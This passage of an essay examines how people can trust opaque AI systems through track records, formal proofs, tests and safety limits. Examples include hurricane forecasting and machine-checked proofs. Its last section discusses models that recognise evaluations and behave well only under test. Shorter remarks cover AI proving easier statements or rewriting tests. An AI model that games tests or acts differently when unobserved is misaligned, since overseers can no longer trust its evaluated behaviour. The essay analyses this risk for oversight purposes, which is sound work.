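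In October 2026, forecasters faced a dilemma similar to the one Michie and Johnston had imagined for their two supervisors. Conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle. Forecasters could not get an explanation from DeepMind's model, but they could check how often it had been right, compare it with other models and watch where the storm went over the next few hours. Isaias made landfall near Destin, in the Panhandle.

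### What the forecasters add

Specialists at the Center decide which models suit a particular storm and blend their forecasts, rather than simply publishing the best model's. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Dan Brown, who heads the Center's operations division, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one forecast to the next. If one model puts a storm 60 miles too far west and another puts it 40 miles too far east, their average is 10 miles out. Specialists also use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure.

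They also change the forecast gradually, because officials planning an evacuation need one that doesn't jump around every six hours. WPLG Local 10 reports that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this. DeepMind's model had the lowest average error for the path of Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, but its forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

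Forecasters have also corrected an opaque model without learning how it works inside. An AI model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) predicted storms' paths well but greatly underestimated their strength. In August 2026 its developers added what ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes as a relatively simple correction to the model's output. In tests on storms from 2025, the correction cut the error in strength to a third of what it had been.

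This is strong evidence for the second counterargument, but weather is an unusually favourable case. The Center makes hundreds of forecasts a year and finds out within five days how good each one was. Its forecasts also don't change where the storm goes, whereas a bank that turns down a borrower never learns whether he would have repaid. Although the forecasters don't understand the model, they understand hurricanes very well, so they can recognise an implausible forecast. A supervisor who understood neither the program nor its subject could judge the program only by its score.

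### Proving that a program works

A track record covers only the cases that have already come up. Formal verification can cover every possible case, including ones nobody has tried. Suppose someone wants a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

1. A person writes the specification: for every whole number n, return 1 + 2 + … + n.
2. An AI writes the program. It can work in a completely different way from the specification. This one returns n(n + 1)/2.
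3. The AI also writes a proof. If n is 0, the sum and the formula are both 0. If the formula is right for some n, adding the next number gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula for n + 1. It is therefore right for 1, 2 and every number after that.
4. A separate program, the proof checker, tests each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.

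The user has to understand the specification and trust the checker, but doesn't have to read the program or the proof. The checker is a small program that people have already verified. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an excellent job for language models because the checker will reject any invalid proof. Muggleton and Michie's duality principle also gave users a readable description of an efficient program, but no procedure for checking that the two agreed.

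A program can be proved correct in ordinary arithmetic and still give a wrong answer on a real machine. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can hold nothing larger than 4,294,967,295. Suppose a program calculates n(n + 1)/2 by multiplying first and then halving. If n is 65,536, then n(n + 1) is 4,295,032,832. The computer drops the part that doesn't fit, and the program returns 32,768 instead of 2,147,516,416.

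### Proofs for 123 libraries

Verification used to take too much work for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs cover the compiled code, the instructions that the processor carries out, which avoids much of the gap between the mathematical model and what the machine runs.

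The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests cannot try every input, because there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible inputs of ten bytes alone, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would take about 38 million years. Claude instead had to prove that no input could cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and all inputs under 64 megabytes.

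*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 25 years to finish. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that a compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction, and that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. The proofs are far outside Michie's human window, but this matters little because a machine can check them.

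The proofs assume a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, so they don't cover other processors or faulty hardware. They also don't cover parts of a library that the 239 tests never use. Most importantly, a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. An image library that turned every photograph into a grey square without crashing would pass. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for the format. That is a stronger result, but few programs have a standard that precise.

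People also have to make sure that the AI proved the right statement. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) warns that newcomers to Lean, a popular proof checker, may trust an AI's proof just because Lean accepts it, when the AI might have proved an easier statement or added an assumption. It suggests keeping the statements in a separate folder, where people can read them, and using other programs to check that the proofs match. This can save a lot of reading. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the theorem fits on one line, while Claude's proof runs to 13 million lines of Lean.

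### When a proof is correct but hard to follow

Mathematicians usually want to know why a statement is true, as well as whether it is. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with a proof that Lean had checked. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Researchers had found faster methods than trying all 2ⁿ settings, but the hypothesis held that any method's running time must have an exponent that grows at least in proportion to n. The refutation showed that the exponent can grow more slowly.

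In "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Lean had already established that the result was correct, but a simpler proof makes it easier to see which idea makes the proof work and whether that idea applies to other problems. This was especially useful because many results about how hard other problems are had assumed the hypothesis.

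STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work, to show that they understand it. In "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" (2026), the program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI. The video doesn't establish that a proof is correct, and an author could recite an AI-written explanation. But the requirement suggests that the committee wants researchers to understand results even when a machine can check them.

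### Half a million lines in 11 days

Most software has not been proved correct, and people accept it because it passes tests. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's "Rewriting Bun in Rust" described how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days. To read that much code in 11 eight-hour days, the engineer would have had to read about 1.7 lines every second. Approval therefore had to depend mainly on automatic checks.

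A translated program is well suited to testing because engineers can give it the same input as the old program and check that the results match. Rust's compiler also rejects many kinds of memory error, except in sections the programmer has marked as unsafe. Engineers still have to make sure the AI cannot rewrite the tests.

A new program is harder to check by testing, because somebody has to decide what it should do before writing the tests, and may forget a case. Engineers also have to change software for years after it passes its first tests. If nobody understands the code, they will depend on an AI to change it and on the tests to show what the change has broken.

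### Limits on what a system may do

People can also make an opaque system safer by restricting it. Suppose an AI controls the pressure in a chemical plant. Engineers could add a simple device that shuts the plant down whenever the pressure passes a fixed limit, regardless of what the AI does. They would need to understand the shutdown device, but not the AI. The Hurricane Center also restricts its AI models, since only its forecasters can issue warnings to the public.

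Michie could accept this arrangement, since people can still understand the part that keeps them safe. It works best when danger has a simple sign, such as high pressure, and stopping is safe. Neither is true of an aircraft in flight, where switching off the controls may be worse than leaving them on. Safety devices can also fail, as the relief valve did at Three Mile Island. A limit strict enough to prevent every kind of harm may also prevent most of the useful work.

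### Rare events

A track record is weak evidence about rare failures. If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it handles n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a failure, a supervisor can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, she would need about three million such cases.

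The missile warning system that worried Michie is an extreme example. Its record can show how often it gives false alarms, but not whether it would detect a real attack, because there has never been one. Tests with simulated attacks help only if the simulations are realistic. Michie's argument is convincing here because understanding what the warning is based on would help a great deal.

Rare storms are less of a problem because there are at least some to learn from. Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, occurred 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025. The Center scores forecasts of it as

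hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

If a forecaster predicts eight episodes, six of which happen, and misses four others, the score is 6/(6 + 4 + 2) = 0.5. The official forecasts scored higher than the models on storms from 2023 to 2025, although the Center did not use AI models for most of that period.

AI may already help with such storms. Google DeepMind reports that its model helped the Center predict how quickly Hurricane Melissa would strengthen before it hit Jamaica in October 2025. NOAA, the agency that runs the Center, found that the model was the best available at predicting Melissa's path. In 2026 the model began producing 1,000 scenarios for each storm instead of 50. If a dangerous outcome has a one-in-200 chance of happening, a set of 50 independent scenarios will miss it about 78 per cent of the time, while a set of 1,000 will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. These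 figures hold only if the model gives the outcome roughly the right probability, which is hard to check for something so rare.

Understanding a system can reveal a rare failure before it happens. OpenAI's researchers understood their sparse model well enough to predict that a very long list would mislead it.

### Changed conditions

A good record is also weaker evidence once conditions change. An aspirin tablet contains the same drug every year, but a hospital may buy a new scanner that produces slightly different images, and the developer may replace the model. Lowry says developers can update AI weather models within months or even weeks, but traditional models once a year at best. Each new version needs its own record. Developers can test it on past storms, as Google DeepMind did, but future storms may differ as the oceans warm.

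Understanding a model would also help predict whether it will keep working under new conditions. The laws of physics will still apply in a warmer ocean, which is a reason to expect a model based on them to keep working, though such models also contain approximations fitted to past weather. Nobody can make the same argument for a learned pattern without knowing what the pattern is. The Hurricane Center can use learned models without this understanding because it keeps checking them and has physics-based ones to compare them with. In WUWF's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026), Wallace Hogsett of the Center similarly says that experts must constantly evaluate new tools. Continued checking will come too late if a system makes one irreversible decision under new conditions.

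### Goals that nobody can write down

Tests and proofs both need a standard to check against. "Never crash" is easy to specify, but nobody can write a complete specification of good medical advice or a fair decision about a job applicant. Even a hurricane forecast has more than one purpose. Training a model only to minimise its average error does not reward steady forecasts, although steadiness helps people decide whether to leave home. The Center therefore now measures steadiness separately.

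Reading a program can show that it is pursuing the wrong goal, even if nobody can fully state the right one. A doctor who sees that a model treats asthma as protective can object without a complete theory of good care. This is a good reason to want the readable goals that Muggleton and Michie proposed. But making a program readable won't settle disagreements about a goal that people already fully understand.

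### Systems that recognise a test

Michie and Johnston compared opacity to the fumes from a car, which an inspector can measure. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Without reading the software, researchers had measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, where it did not recognise a test, and found far more pollution than in the laboratory.

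This approach depends on disguising the tests. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that a model is the kind that misbehaves whenever it thinks it is not being tested. If such a model recognises every test, it will pass them all, just as a safe model would, so after 1,000 tests the chance is still one in 100. If it fails to recognise one test in 100, 1,000 tests will almost certainly catch it. A weather model cannot detect that it is being scored, but language models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes seem to recognise tests.

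Michie's argument is strongest against systems like this, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Supervisors need to know what produces the good behaviour. Interpretation tools can sometimes help, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, but they explain only part of what happens in a large model. Until they explain more, developers have to monitor the model in ordinary use and limit the damage it could do there.
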